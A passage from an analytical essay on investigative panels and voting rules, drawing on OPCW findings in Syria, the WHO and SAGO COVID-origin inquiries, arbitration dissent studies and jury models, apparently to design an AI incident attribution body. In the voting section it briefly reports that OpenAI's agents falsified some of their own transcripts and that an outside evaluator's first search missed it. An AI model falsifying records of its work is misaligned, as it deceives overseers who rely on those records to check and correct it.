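The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in the ten days or so before Khan Shaykhun. It concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once, the chlorine on a hospital. Based on figures in Al-Bab (2020), the attacks affected at least 106 people. According to TRT World's *Syrian regime air force behind chemical attacks, OPCW team finds*, the team identified individuals, but their names were redacted from the published version. The team's head said that such attacks could only have taken place on orders from the higher military command, but this was an inference, since the team had no copy of an order.

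In 2021 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped chlorine on Saraqib in February 2018 (Global Issues, *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon*, 2021). Days later the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any state.

In its January 2023 report on Douma, the team concluded that at least one helicopter of an elite Syrian unit, the Tiger Forces, had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings, killing 43 people whom the team could name (OPCW, 2023). Although the parties were excluded, the OPCW's own experts had already disagreed about the case. One inspector had argued in a leaked assessment that someone had probably placed the cylinders by hand, and Russia used the assessment to attack the organisation. In its fourth report, in 2024, the team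 blamed Islamic State for another mustard attack on Marea.

The Mechanism reached a finding on Khan Shaykhun in less than seven months, but a finding on Douma took almost five years. Russia's vetoes caused part of that delay because they left no team in place when the Douma attack happened. Syria's refusal to admit the new team also contributed.

### After the government fell

President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. Two months later a member of the team entered the country for the first time, as part of an OPCW delegation that met the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa. In September 2025 the new authorities gave the team documents, the first time Syria had cooperated with any of its investigations.

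The team used them in its fifth report, published in January 2026, on a chlorine attack in Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016 (the town appears in the Mechanism's open cases under another spelling). The fact-finding mission had established in 2022 that someone had used a chlorine cylinder as a weapon there, according to OPCW (2022). Four years later, the team found that a helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces had dropped the cylinder, injuring 35 people whom the team could name. It also tested the theory that the attack was staged, partly by simulating more than 40,000 trajectories for the cylinder, and found no concrete information to support the old government's position.

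Even with Syria's full cooperation, security and logistical problems kept the team from reaching Kafr Zeita. After consulting experts, the team decided that a visit so long after the attack would have added little. The Mechanism had made the same argument about Umm Hawsh. In March the OPCW added a note to the report's table of cylinder markings, pointing out that industrial cylinders are made for multiple uses.

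In September 2026 the OPCW confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The bombs undermine the old government's claim to have given up its whole arsenal. In October the director of a Syrian documentation centre said that Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents, including material on who had ordered attacks, according to the state news agency's *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). Nothing published by early December appears to have overturned the earlier attributions.

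The archives may hold the flight records and orders that the Mechanism lacked for Khan Shaykhun. But the 2018 decision does not cover that case, because the Mechanism had already reported on it. Prosecutors, or the UN office that prepares case files for them, would probably have to examine the documents instead. They would need to authenticate them carefully, because the new government is not a neutral source. Al-Sharaa founded the Nusra Front, which had fighters in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the theory that the attack was staged would implicate them.

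### Who could end the mandate

The Syrian case shows that a panel with no members from the parties to the conflict can name a government as responsible, even during the war. But such a panel is vulnerable, because Syria's ally could decide whether it continued, even though Syria had no vote on the findings. A state can end its own panel even more easily, as the United States did in January 2025 when it dismissed the members of its Cyber Safety Review Board.

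The one-year term made the Mechanism especially vulnerable because any permanent member of the Council could end it by vetoing its renewal. If the Council had set no end date, Russia would have needed a new resolution to close the Mechanism, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed that. But Russia might not have voted for an open-ended mandate in 2015, in which case the only options were a panel that Russia could end or no panel.

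## The origin of COVID-19: joint and expert panels that could not settle the question

When the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, set out to find the origin of COVID-19, China held most of the evidence and supplied half of the investigators. Syria could keep investigators away from evidence, but it had no seat on the panel that judged its conduct. The first known outbreak of COVID-19 was in the Chinese city of Wuhan in December 2019, and by 2025 countries had reported more than 7 million deaths. Scientists still dispute whether the virus, SARS-CoV-2, reached people from animals or through an accident at one of the Wuhan laboratories that studied related viruses.

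WHO was formally looking only for a cause. Mike Ryan, who ran its emergencies programme, said the aim was to find answers, "not culprits", according to the Pulitzer Center. But a laboratory accident would have made a Chinese institution answerable for the pandemic, so China had as much reason to resist that finding as it would have had in an inquiry into blame.

### A joint study on agreed terms

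In May 2020 WHO's member states asked its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, to identify the "zoonotic" (animal) source of the virus. WHO and China then negotiated terms of reference, dated 31 July, for a study in China (WHO, 2020). Chinese scientists would carry out an agreed list of short-term studies, and a joint team would review them and plan longer ones. China therefore helped decide what the investigators would study, as OpenAI did with METR.

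The joint team had 17 Chinese and 17 international members, according to its report (WHO 2021). Ten of the international members were outside experts from ten countries, and the other seven were experts and support staff from WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health. WHO chose the outside experts and sent the list to China, which replied about two weeks later that it had no objection. Peter Ben Embarek, a food safety scientist at WHO, co-led the team with Liang Wannian of China.

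Every member served in a personal capacity with an equal say, but in practice the Chinese members were closer to members appointed by a party to the dispute. They presented the results at a press conference held by China's health ministry, the National Health Commission, according to its transcript, *WHO-convened Global Study of the Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021).

The study in Wuhan lasted 28 days, from 14 January to 10 February 2021, and the international members spent the first 14 in quarantine. They received many of the further analyses they asked for. They saw unpublished results from 923 environmental samples taken at the Huanan market, where many of the early patients had worked or shopped, and learned which farms had supplied the market's wild animal traders. A team without Chinese members would probably have found out much less.

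Chinese researchers had done most of the analysis. Some of the visiting experts said they had been given local researchers' reports instead of being allowed to do their own work, according to The Nation Thailand's *WHO origin hunters push back as report assailed from all sides*. This mattered most in the search for early infections. Chinese health institutions had reviewed 76,253 records of respiratory illness from October and November 2019 and picked out 92 possible cases, all of which were ruled out after further tests and review. The visitors could not check that selection against the raw records. Ben Embarek attributed this to privacy law and the size of the dataset, and the team recommended a second review.

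### How the team ranked the hypotheses

The team rated four routes by which the virus could have reached people, using a five-step scale of opinion that it called arbitrary in its report. It rated spread through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" and direct spread from the original host, perhaps a bat, "possible to likely". It rated arrival on frozen food "possible" and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". The team proposed follow-up studies for every route except a laboratory incident.

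The evidence for that last rating came largely from the laboratories themselves. The team visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology on 3 February. Staff said they had searched their records and samples and found nothing like the virus, and that antibody tests on employees were negative. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said the answers had satisfied the team that there was no obvious problem, but that a true forensic examination was "not what we are there to do". Ben Embarek later said the team could ask whatever it liked but could not consult any documents, according to Medical Xpress' *Documentary probing COVID source puts China lab back under spotlight* (2021).

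The team rated the frozen-food route two steps higher than a laboratory accident, on weak evidence. It conceded that such an introduction would have been "extraordinary" in 2019, when the virus was not circulating widely. The Chinese government liked this theory because it could place the origin abroad. The team could fairly have thought a laboratory accident less likely than an animal source, but the evidence alone does not seem to explain why it rated an accident so far below frozen food.

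The workplan, in the annexes that WHO (2021) published with the report, required the entire team to endorse every output, so either side could block a sentence. At WHO's *Press briefing by the international team studying the origins of the COVID-19* (2021), held on 30 March, Ben Embarek said that members had argued until they reached a consensus on every issue, and would have published their separate views if they had failed. He thought a report with two or three sets of views "would not have been very helpful". He acknowledged political pressure from all sides, but said nobody had pressed the team to remove a critical element.

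U.S. Right to Know's *WHO leader and Wuhan Institute of Virology collaborator clashed in 'ugly' meeting* gives a different account. It cites an email in which Peter Daszak, one of the ten outside experts, mentions a "poll", and interprets this as a vote supervised by Chinese authorities, in which 17 Chinese and ten international members took part. If so, the Chinese members had 63 per cent of the votes. However, the group campaigns on this issue, and the poll could also have been an informal count on the way to a consensus. Daszak also had an interest, because his organisation, EcoHealth Alliance, had funded research at the Wuhan institute. WHO reviewed the members' declared interests and found that they did not interfere with the team's independence.

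Ben Embarek described the negotiation in more detail in a Danish television documentary broadcast in August 2021. Forty-eight hours before the mission ended, the two sides had still not agreed to mention the laboratory at all. According to ScandAsia's *Following interview with Danish researcher*, they then agreed, as a compromise, that the report would mention the hypothesis but call it "extremely unlikely" and recommend no further study. Ben Embarek also thought it a likely hypothesis that a laboratory employee had caught the virus while collecting samples from bats, a possibility the joint report had not mentioned.

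WHO replied that the interviews dated from March and April and contained no change of position, according to SCMP's *WHO denies shift on Covid-19 origin probe*. That makes the case worse, because it means Ben Embarek was describing the compromise at about the time he was defending the consensus in public. His two accounts can both be true, since the laboratory hypothesis stayed in the report but the Chinese side had agreed to include it only on terms that made it look settled.

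Tedros distanced himself from the ranking on the day the report came out. He said the team had told him it had difficulty getting raw data (McGregor, 2021, *WHO says its own report on COVID origin is inadequate*). He also said he did not think the assessment of a laboratory leak had been extensive enough, and offered to send specialists (UN News, 2021, *COVID-19 origins report inconclusive*). SCMP pointed out that he had agreed to the scope of the study himself the previous July. Fourteen governments, including the United States, complained in a joint statement that the team had lacked complete, original data and samples.

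Mannix reports in *WHO's Wuhan team fears time is short to find answers* that in July 2021 China rejected WHO's plan for the second phase. The international members warned that important evidence could soon disappear. Chinese scientists did carry out one of the studies those members had recommended. They tested 43,850 blood samples donated in Wuhan before the outbreak and reported no antibodies to the virus.

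### SAGO: experts without the records

WHO replaced the joint team with a panel that China could not veto, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). WHO appointed its 27 members as individuals, and one worked for the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Under its terms of reference (WHO, 2021), SAGO had to independently evaluate all available findings on the origin of the virus, advise on further studies, and design a general method for investigating new diseases. It could not demand records, and it would have needed China's permission to visit Wuhan.

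The group's final report, WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), came out on 27 June 2025 after 52 meetings. Members wrote that they had no original raw data from any source. WHO had asked China for about 500 genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets and where they came from, and the laboratories' biosafety and staff health records. China supplied none of this. It proposed instead that investigators examine laboratories in other countries that did similar work, and in April 2025 it declared its part in tracing the origin finished.

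Other governments besides China also withheld evidence. The United States did not let WHO see the data behind its intelligence assessments, and Germany said that its report was not yet ready.

One episode suggests how much the missing data might matter. Chinese researchers collected samples at the Huanan market in January 2020, but China did not release an important part of the genetic data from them until 2023. Outside scientists analysed the data and found DNA from animals that can catch the virus in the same stalls as traces of the virus. SAGO, which had learned of the data only from those scientists, called this the most compelling evidence of a possible spillover from animals. The finding did not prove that any animal had been infected, since an infected trader could also have left the virus there.

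SAGO concluded that "the weight of available evidence" suggested the virus had come from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It could not say when or where this had happened, or whether people first caught the virus at the market or it only spread there. It found no evidence for the frozen-food theory and no scientific support for deliberate manipulation of the virus. It could neither rule out nor prove a laboratory accident, because it had not seen the records it needed.

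Only 23 of SAGO's 27 members appear as authors. Carlos Morel resigned two weeks before publication and asked SAGO to leave his name off. Yungui Yang of the Beijing Institute of Genomics, Vladimir Dedkov of the Pasteur Institute in Russia and Sowath Ly of the Institut Pasteur in Cambodia made the same request. Maria Guzman of Cuba signed, but a footnote records that she objected to evaluating the laboratory hypothesis at all.

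SAGO gave no reasons for the four withdrawals. Yang and perhaps Dedkov might have faced trouble at home for signing, but members can also withdraw over scientific or procedural disagreements, and nothing SAGO has published shows that a government pressed them. Guzman's footnote is more useful to readers because she says in it what she disagreed with. None of the absences delayed the report, since SAGO, unlike the joint team, did not need every member's endorsement.

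*Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (Global Issues, 2025) reports critics' complaints that SAGO had added little, but SAGO went further than the director-general's summary of its work. It said that one hypothesis was better supported than the others and that it could not properly test the main rival. In his press statement (WHO, 2025), the director-general, Tedros, said that all hypotheses "must remain on the table", which could suggest that they were equally well supported.

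### One government, several answers

The American intelligence agencies disagreed even though they did not have to negotiate wording with China. In 2021 four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments, judged with low confidence that the first human infection had most likely come from an animal. One agency judged with moderate confidence that it had come from a laboratory incident. Three others could not decide.

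These confidence levels describe the quality of the evidence, not how likely the conclusion is. An agency reports low confidence when its information is thin, fragmentary or doubtful, and moderate confidence when the information is credible but not well enough corroborated. An agency can therefore think a laboratory accident is the much more likely explanation and still report low confidence.

By June 2023, when the government published an update, the Department of Energy had joined the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in favouring a laboratory incident, though for different reasons. The department had low confidence in this view, and the FBI had moderate confidence. The National Intelligence Council and four agencies still favoured an animal origin, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and one other agency remained undecided. In January 2025 the CIA also came to favour a research-related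 origin, with low confidence. It reportedly changed its view after re-examining existing material rather than because of new intelligence. SAGO could not assess the CIA's reasoning because the agency had not published its report.

None of the agencies thought that China had developed the virus as a weapon, and almost all thought that nobody had genetically engineered it. In 2023 they reported no direct evidence that the Wuhan institute had a biosafety incident or held the virus before the pandemic. The 2021 assessment attributed the remaining disagreement largely to the different weight that agencies gave to intelligence reports and scientific papers, and to gaps in both. Agencies could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence, though better evidence would probably have narrowed the differences.

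The same assessment offered an explanation for China's secrecy that did not assume guilt. The agencies thought the Chinese government was itself unsure where an investigation would lead and resented other countries using the issue to put pressure on it. If they were right, the refusal to hand over the laboratory records is weak evidence about what is in them.

### Divided by evidence or by interest

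A body can fail to agree because its members weigh the same facts differently, or because some of them have too much at stake to accept a particular answer. The two causes can look alike in a final report. It can help to check whether the split follows the parties to the dispute, and whether anyone changes position as evidence or analysis develops.

The intelligence agencies seem to have disagreed over the evidence. They all worked for the same government, and two moved from undecided to favouring a laboratory origin while others did not change their positions. Agency habits or political influence could also explain the split, but the published record does not show that anyone dictated the answers. In Congress, the split followed party lines. The Republican-led House subcommittee on the pandemic argued for a laboratory origin in its December 2024 report. Its Democratic staff published a separate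 report after the same hearings, saying that the origin was unknown and that both explanations were plausible. SAGO found no new evidence on the origin in either report.

The joint study lacked evidence, and its members also had conflicting interests. The Chinese and international sides argued over whether to mention the laboratory and settled the matter by bargaining over the wording. Differences in how members weighed the evidence may have played some part, because many scientists on both sides sincerely thought an animal source more likely. But this can't explain why the Chinese side resisted even mentioning a laboratory, or why the team proposed no study of it.

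Missing evidence is enough to explain why SAGO could not settle the question. Its members could rank the hypotheses but could not test one of them, and they named the records they would need to do so. Pressure may have caused some of the withdrawals, but it did not visibly change the conclusion.

Four of the 23 people who signed SAGO's report had also been among the ten outside experts on the joint team: Thea Fischer, John Watson, Hung Nguyen-Viet and Elmoubasher Farag. In 2021 they put their names to the view that a laboratory accident was "extremely unlikely", but in 2025 they agreed that nobody could assess that possibility without the laboratories' records, which were missing both times. Four more years of refusals to release the records may have changed some minds, but the members were also no longer negotiating the text with China, which held them.

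The 2021 consensus was more definite than the evidence supported, and it discouraged studies that might have tested it. It also did not last, as Tedros questioned the assessment the same day and the team's own leader undermined it within months. If the two sides had published their disagreement over the laboratory, they could still have agreed on the epidemiology and the market data, and readers would have known which parts of the report were scientific findings and which were negotiated. China might have refused to sign such a report, or to admit the team if it had expected one. Losing the visit would have mattered, because the team's work there produced data that SAGO was still using in 2025.

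SAGO's inconclusive report has held up better because it separates what the evidence supports from what nobody has been allowed to check. It ends with a list of studies still to be done, including tests on archived samples, checks on the farms that supplied the markets and an independent review of the laboratories, and notes which ones are still possible. But governments don't have to act on the list, and one that withholds its records risks little more than being named in it. China has avoided any finding against its laboratories, although it has also lost the chance to clear them.

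## How party-appointed members vote, and what unanimity does

The joint team in Wuhan could publish only what its Chinese members endorsed. How much harm such a rule does depends on what members do when the evidence implicates the side that chose them. The best record of this comes from investment arbitration, where foreign investors bring claims against governments, usually under a treaty. Each side typically picks one arbitrator, and a third presides. Two votes decide a case, and a member who disagrees can write a dissent, so outsiders can sometimes see who voted which way. These panels rule on legal claims and compensation, whereas an investigating body has to work out what happened. But the accused government chooses one of the people who will judge it, as Russia did for the Dogger Bank inquiry.

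### Who dissents, and in whose favour

In 2009 the Dutch arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg finished a survey of about 150 published awards and decisions. Van den Berg (2015), in *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent*, reports that party-appointed arbitrators dissented in 34 cases, or 22 per cent. The losing side had appointed every dissenter. He suspected that parties now expected their arbitrators to dissent after a defeat, and proposed that party-appointed arbitrators stop dissenting until the profession had dealt with the problem.

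Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, objects that this count treats every separate opinion as a dissent. In one case Egypt's appointee agreed with the whole award and doubted only that interest should compound quarterly. In another, Jordan's appointee wanted the investors to pay two-thirds of the tribunal's costs for one stage instead of half. Van den Berg thinks such quibbles make matters worse, because an arbitrator with no principled objection had no reason to write separately. A similar count by the law scholar Sergio Puig, which Rogers also criticises, covered 54 separate opinions. Puig could not tell which side 19 of them favoured, but the other 35 favoured the side that appointed the author.

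Newer studies have found the same pattern in a weaker form. Gáspár-Szilágyi and Létourneau-Tremblay (2020), in *A question of impartiality*, studied 117 dissents by 87 arbitrators and found that the losing side's appointees dissented roughly three times as often as other arbitrators. Peinhardt and Miller (2026), in *Dissenting for career advancement*, covered investment cases decided by 2022 and found a dissent in 14 per cent of them. In arbitrators' first dissents, investors' appointees favoured the investor 70 per cent of the time and states' appointees favoured the state 76 per cent of the time, both well below van den Berg's figure. The gap may come from the choice of cases or from how the researchers classified the opinions.

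In the great majority of cases, then, the losing side's appointee signed the award. This is the main point in the defence of party appointments by Charles Brower, an American arbitrator, and Rosenberg. *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale* notes that 78 per cent of van den Berg's cases had no dissent, and puts the dissent rate for 2010 at 12 per cent, compared with 62 per cent at the US Supreme Court. That comparison is weak, because no litigant picks a Supreme Court justice and the court mostly takes cases that have already divided other judges.

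A unanimous award may also hide a bargain. An appointee who expects to lose can offer to sign in return for lower damages, which could serve the appointing side better than a dissent. A finding on who ran an AI agent is harder to split than a sum of money, but members of an investigating body can still bargain over the wording, as the team in Wuhan did about the laboratory.

### Chosen for their views or swayed by the appointment

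Brower and Rosenberg attribute the pattern of dissents to how lawyers choose arbitrators. A competent lawyer looks for someone whose outlook already fits the client's case, so the arbitrator can dissent in the client's favour in good faith. Van den Berg replied that a shared outlook might explain a number of dissents but hardly all of them. The lower percentages in the 2026 data weaken his reply. In the same data, Brower has written ten dissents, more than anyone else.

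Puig (2016), in *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, distinguishes two effects. The selection effect comes from parties choosing arbitrators who already lean their way. The affiliation effect occurs when the appointment itself leads arbitrators to favour whoever appointed them, perhaps without noticing. Researchers cannot separate the two using past awards, because parties never pick their arbitrators at random.

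Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, gave practising arbitrators a short account of an invented dispute and asked how they would divide the costs of the arbitration. At random, some read that one of the parties had appointed them, while others had a blind appointment, meaning that they did not know who had chosen them. Among 266 participants, a party appointment made people about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay.

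That is a large effect from one sentence of text, since nobody in the experiment stood to gain anything. But a half-hour survey is very different from a case that lasts two or three years, as Rogers points out, and colleagues may talk an arbitrator out of a first impression. Arbitrators also have wide discretion over how to divide costs, so the effect could be smaller on a question of fact with strong evidence, such as which server sent a command. Puig concedes that the experiment cannot show how one member's bias changes a three-member tribunal's decision.

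Real appointees also have careers to think about. Peinhardt and Miller tracked the later work of 472 arbitrators. After a first dissent in favour of an investor, the probability that an arbitrator's next roles would be as an investor's appointee was 19 percentage points higher. The equivalent figure for states was 27 points. But dissenters were less likely to preside over a panel afterwards. These are correlations, and some of the dissenters already had a reputation for leaning one way. Still, the incentive resembles the one METR admitted to when it wrote that it did not want developers to regret inviting outsiders in.

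Blind appointment would deal with the affiliation effect but not with selection, because each side could still nominate a sympathiser. Blinding would also be hard to maintain in AI disputes. Few people outside the labs can interpret an advanced model's logs, and many of the people with that skill have worked for a lab, so nominees could often guess who had nominated them.

Rogers defends party appointees on other grounds. People who value civility and agreement tend to settle on an answer before they have considered the alternatives, and a member with a reason to object makes the others defend their reasoning. Egypt's engineers did this to the NTSB in the EgyptAir case, though they had no vote. A nominee who takes part in the deliberations could also leak information. In a boundary dispute between Croatia and Slovenia, surveillance tapes allegedly caught Slovenia's arbitrator passing on the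 tribunal's secret discussions and planning tactics with his government's side. A lab's nominee on an AI panel might see a competitor's training methods as well as the panel's drafts.

### A tripartite committee that works by consensus

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, has a Committee on Freedom of Association, which since 1951 has examined complaints that governments have violated the rights of trade unions or employers' organisations. According to FIDH's *Complaints Regarding Freedom of Association*, a guide by an international federation of human rights groups, the committee has an independent chair and three members each from governments, employers and workers. Nine deputies now take part on the same terms. Under the procedures in the ILO's *Compendium of rules applicable to the Governing Body* (2021), all of them sit in a personal capacity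 and always try to reach unanimous decisions.

The committee can do this largely because it excludes the people with the most at stake. Nobody from the accused state, and no official of the national organisation that complained, may take part in a case, be in the room or receive the documents. The ILO's *411th Report of the Committee on Freedom of Association* (2025) records that the Japanese member left for two cases about Japan when the committee met in May and June 2025. The employers, workers and government officials who then had to agree were all from other countries, and none was defending a party to the case.

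The committee also decides whether a law or practice complies with the principles of freedom of association, which is easier to agree on than who carried out an act. If armed men attack a union's office, for example, the committee does not need to identify them. It considers whether the government has ensured that unions can operate freely on its territory, and it usually treats accusations against private persons in the same way. In the terms used here, it can hold a state answerable without technical or operational attribution.

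The committee works from documents and cannot force a government to reply. If the two sides' statements contradict each other and neither offers valid evidence, it can ask the complainant for more information, and the government may answer again. If a government ignores repeated requests, the committee may report on the substance of the case without the government's account. In June 2025, ten cases had reached that stage.

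Members who are not ready to conclude can issue an interim report. The committee had 96 cases before it at that meeting, apart from those it was following up. It examined 17, closed two with definitive reports, asked to be kept informed in three and reached interim conclusions in twelve. One of the twelve was a complaint against Iran that unions had first lodged in 2006. Members can maintain consensus much more easily when they don't have to reach a final conclusion, but a port or a software company that has lost its data cannot wait 19 years for one.

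Under its own procedures, the committee does not charge or condemn governments. It awards no money, and FIDH warns that a complaint about past harm that a government can no longer repair is unlikely to lead to direct action. The committee does not consider questions about working conditions, social security or land ownership, and it draws no general conclusions about a country from vague allegations. It reports to the ILO's Governing Body and may advise that body to draw a government's attention to a problem.

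The ILO's consensus has failed when a question affected the interests of an entire group. Employers and workers have argued since the 1950s over whether a 1948 convention on the freedom to organise protects the right to strike. In 2012 the employers' group refused to discuss cases involving strikes, and another tripartite ILO committee examined no cases of non-compliance that year. The Governing Body eventually voted to put the question to the International Court of Justice, where neither group has a seat. In May 2026 the judges held by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike.

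A tripartite AI body could copy the committee's rule on exclusion, but it would work less well with so few labs. Thousands of employers can supply a replacement with no stake in the complaint. If OpenAI's member stepped aside, the replacement would probably come from a competitor, which might want OpenAI blamed or fear that the same reasoning would soon apply to its own models. A finding that developers are responsible for whatever their agents do would affect every lab, as the right to strike affects every employer.

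### What a refusing member does to the odds

To see how much the voting rule matters, suppose that each impartial member judges correctly with probability 0.8, whatever the truth is, and that the members' mistakes are independent. The 0.8 is an assumption, since nobody has measured how often investigators are right.

If the accused was responsible, three impartial members who are each right with probability 0.8 all vote to attribute with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. A majority needs only two of them, which raises the probability to 0.512 + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, where the 3 counts the ways exactly two can be right. If the accused was not responsible, each member votes to attribute with probability 0.2, so a false attribution passes with probability 0.2³ = 0.008 under unanimity and 0.008 + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.104 under majority.

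If one of the three seats goes to a nominee of the accused who never votes to attribute, a panel that requires unanimity can never attribute the incident. Under majority rule, both of the other members have to agree, so the probability is 0.8² = 0.64 for a true attribution and 0.2² = 0.04 for a false one.

Adding two neutral members offsets much of the effect of one member who always refuses. Three of five votes are needed, so at least three of the four impartial members must agree. The panel then accepts a true attribution with probability 0.8⁴ + 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.819 and a false one with probability 0.2⁴ + 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.027. But if two of the five always refuse, say a lab's nominee and one from its home government, the remaining three must all agree. The majority rule then has the same effect as requiring unanimity among the neutral members, and the probabilities are again 0.512 and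 0.008.

| Panel | Votes needed | True attribution passes | False attribution passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three impartial | 3 of 3 | 0.512 | 0.008 |
| Three impartial | 2 of 3 | 0.896 | 0.104 |
| Two impartial, one always refuses | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Two impartial, one always refuses | 2 of 3 | 0.640 | 0.040 |
| Four impartial, one always refuses | 3 of 5 | 0.819 | 0.027 |
| Three impartial, two always refuse | 3 of 5 | 0.512 | 0.008 |
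| Three impartial, one always refuses, one always attributes | 3 of 5 | 0.896 | 0.104 |

The last row adds a nominee of the accuser whose vote is just as fixed. The two partisans cancel out, so the outcome depends on whether two of the three neutral members agree, as it did with the neutral admirals at Dogger Bank. On a panel of three, two such partisans would leave the decision to the one neutral member.

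Under majority voting, a member who always refuses to make a finding makes findings rarer but more reliable. If the accused was as likely as not to be responsible before the investigation, a majority finding by three impartial members is right 90 per cent of the time. If one of the three always refuses, it is right 94 per cent of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.68). But a refusing member also makes the absence of a finding less informative. When three impartial members fail to reach unanimity, there is still about a one in three chance that the accused was responsible. If one of the three always refuses, the panel can never reach a unanimous finding, so the absence of one carries no information.

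A member who never votes to attribute responsibility is the worst case. In investment arbitration, most members appointed by the losing side accept the result, at least formally. If the accused party's nominee refuses to attribute responsibility one time in five and otherwise judges like the other members, a true attribution passes with probability 0.41 under unanimity and 0.84 under majority voting. But states accused of killing civilians may well appoint more stubborn members than states being sued by a mining company.

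The assumption of independence is much harder to defend. Members of an investigating body read the same logs, hear the same experts and discuss the case for months, so one misleading piece of evidence can mislead them all. Suppose that this happens in one case out of ten, and that otherwise their mistakes are independent, with each member still right 80 per cent of the time overall. Three impartial members would then unanimously approve a false attribution with probability 0.101, compared with 0.008 if all their mistakes were independent. A majority would approve one with probability 0.131. Adding members can't bring either figure below 0.1. OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their own transcripts, and METR's first search missed it. A unanimous vote would not have protected against that error if the members had relied on that search, however many members there were.

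### Can unanimity convict the innocent?

The calculation also assumes that members vote as they see the evidence. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that rational jurors would not always do so under a unanimity rule.

Their argument starts from the observation that under unanimity a single vote changes the outcome only when everyone else has voted to convict. One member of a panel of three might have evidence that points to innocence. If the other two vote to convict, and do so honestly, two pieces of evidence point to guilt and one to innocence, which makes guilt 80 per cent likely. Since this member's vote matters only in that case, he or she should vote to convict, despite his or her own evidence, if the standard is only that guilt is more likely than not.

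If everyone reasoned like this all the time, votes to convict would mean nothing, and nobody would have grounds to follow them. In the stable outcome, members with evidence of innocence vote to convict some of the time. Call this share s. A guilty defendant then gets each vote with probability 0.8 + 0.2s, and an innocent one with probability 0.2 + 0.8s. The member's own evidence makes innocence four times as likely as guilt, so the two votes from colleagues must make guilt four times as likely to balance it:

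((0.8 + 0.2s) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8s))² = 4

This gives s = 2/7, or about 29 per cent. All three members now vote to convict a guilty defendant with probability (6/7)³ = 0.630 and an innocent one with probability (3/7)³ = 0.079. The risk to the innocent is ten times the 0.008 under honest voting, though still below the 0.104 under majority. With five members, unanimity becomes the riskier rule, convicting an innocent defendant with probability 0.111, compared with 0.058 under majority. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that as a jury grows, this risk falls towards zero under majority but not under unanimity.

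These figures apply when the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. On the panel of three, members who insist on being more than 80 per cent sure would vote honestly again, because two colleagues' votes would not persuade them. On a panel of five, the equivalent threshold is about 98 per cent.

Peter Coughlan replied in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) that the model leaves out two features of real juries. An acquittal normally has to be unanimous too, and a jury that can't agree produces a mistrial, after which prosecutors may try the case again. A juror's vote then matters both when all the others vote to convict and when they all vote to acquit. A juror whose vote matters can therefore no longer assume that the others saw evidence of guilt, and honest voting is rational under a much wider range of conditions.

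Jurors also talk before they vote. Coughlan showed that if they have similar standards of doubt, they have no reason to hide what they think in a preliminary poll. When members share their evidence honestly, they all vote on the same combined evidence, so the result depends on their standard of proof and hardly at all on the voting rule. If the panel of three attributes responsibility whenever it is more likely than not, two of the three pieces of evidence are enough, which gives the 0.896 and 0.104 of majority rule. If members want to be more than 80 per cent sure, they need all three pieces, which gives the 0.512 and 0.008 of unanimity.

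Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Each group had to guess which of two colours a jar was, and each member privately saw one ball drawn from it. Seven of the jar's ten balls matched its colour. Groups of three or six voted either by majority or under a rule that required unanimity to choose the colour that stood for conviction. Some groups held a preliminary poll.

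Without a poll, people did vote against their own clue under unanimity, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had feared. Those whose ball suggested innocence voted to convict a little over a third of the time in groups of three, close to the predicted 31 per cent, and nearly half the time in groups of six, where the theory predicted 65 per cent. Even so, groups wrongly convicted less often under unanimity than under majority, contrary to the theory.

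It is less clear whether discussion still helps when members want different things. David Austen-Smith and Feddersen proved in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006) that unanimity supports fully honest debate only if everyone knows that all members share the same preferences. But people were more open in the laboratory. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv let groups chat freely before voting, some with shared interests and some with conflicting ones. Participants generally revealed what they knew, and the differences between voting rules shrank considerably. However, they were playing for small sums and did not represent a government or company.

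### How often juries fail to agree

If twelve jurors each judged a guilty defendant correctly with probability 0.8, independently and without talking, all twelve would vote to convict only 7 per cent of the time, and almost all the other trials would end without a verdict. Real juries seldom fail to agree. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that about 5.6 per cent of juries hung in American states that required unanimity and 3.1 per cent in states that accepted a large majority. A 2002 study by the National Center for State Courts, *Are Hung Juries a Problem?*, put the average at 6.2 per cent in about 30 large urban courts. The federal rate was under 3 per cent.

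Jurors hear the same evidence, much of it strong, and then argue until most of the doubters give way. The low rate of hung juries shows that requiring unanimity among people with no stake in the case prevents far fewer verdicts than would be expected if jurors voted independently. Some of the doubters who gave way may have been right, but the rate of hung juries doesn't measure how many.

### From the jury room to an investigating body

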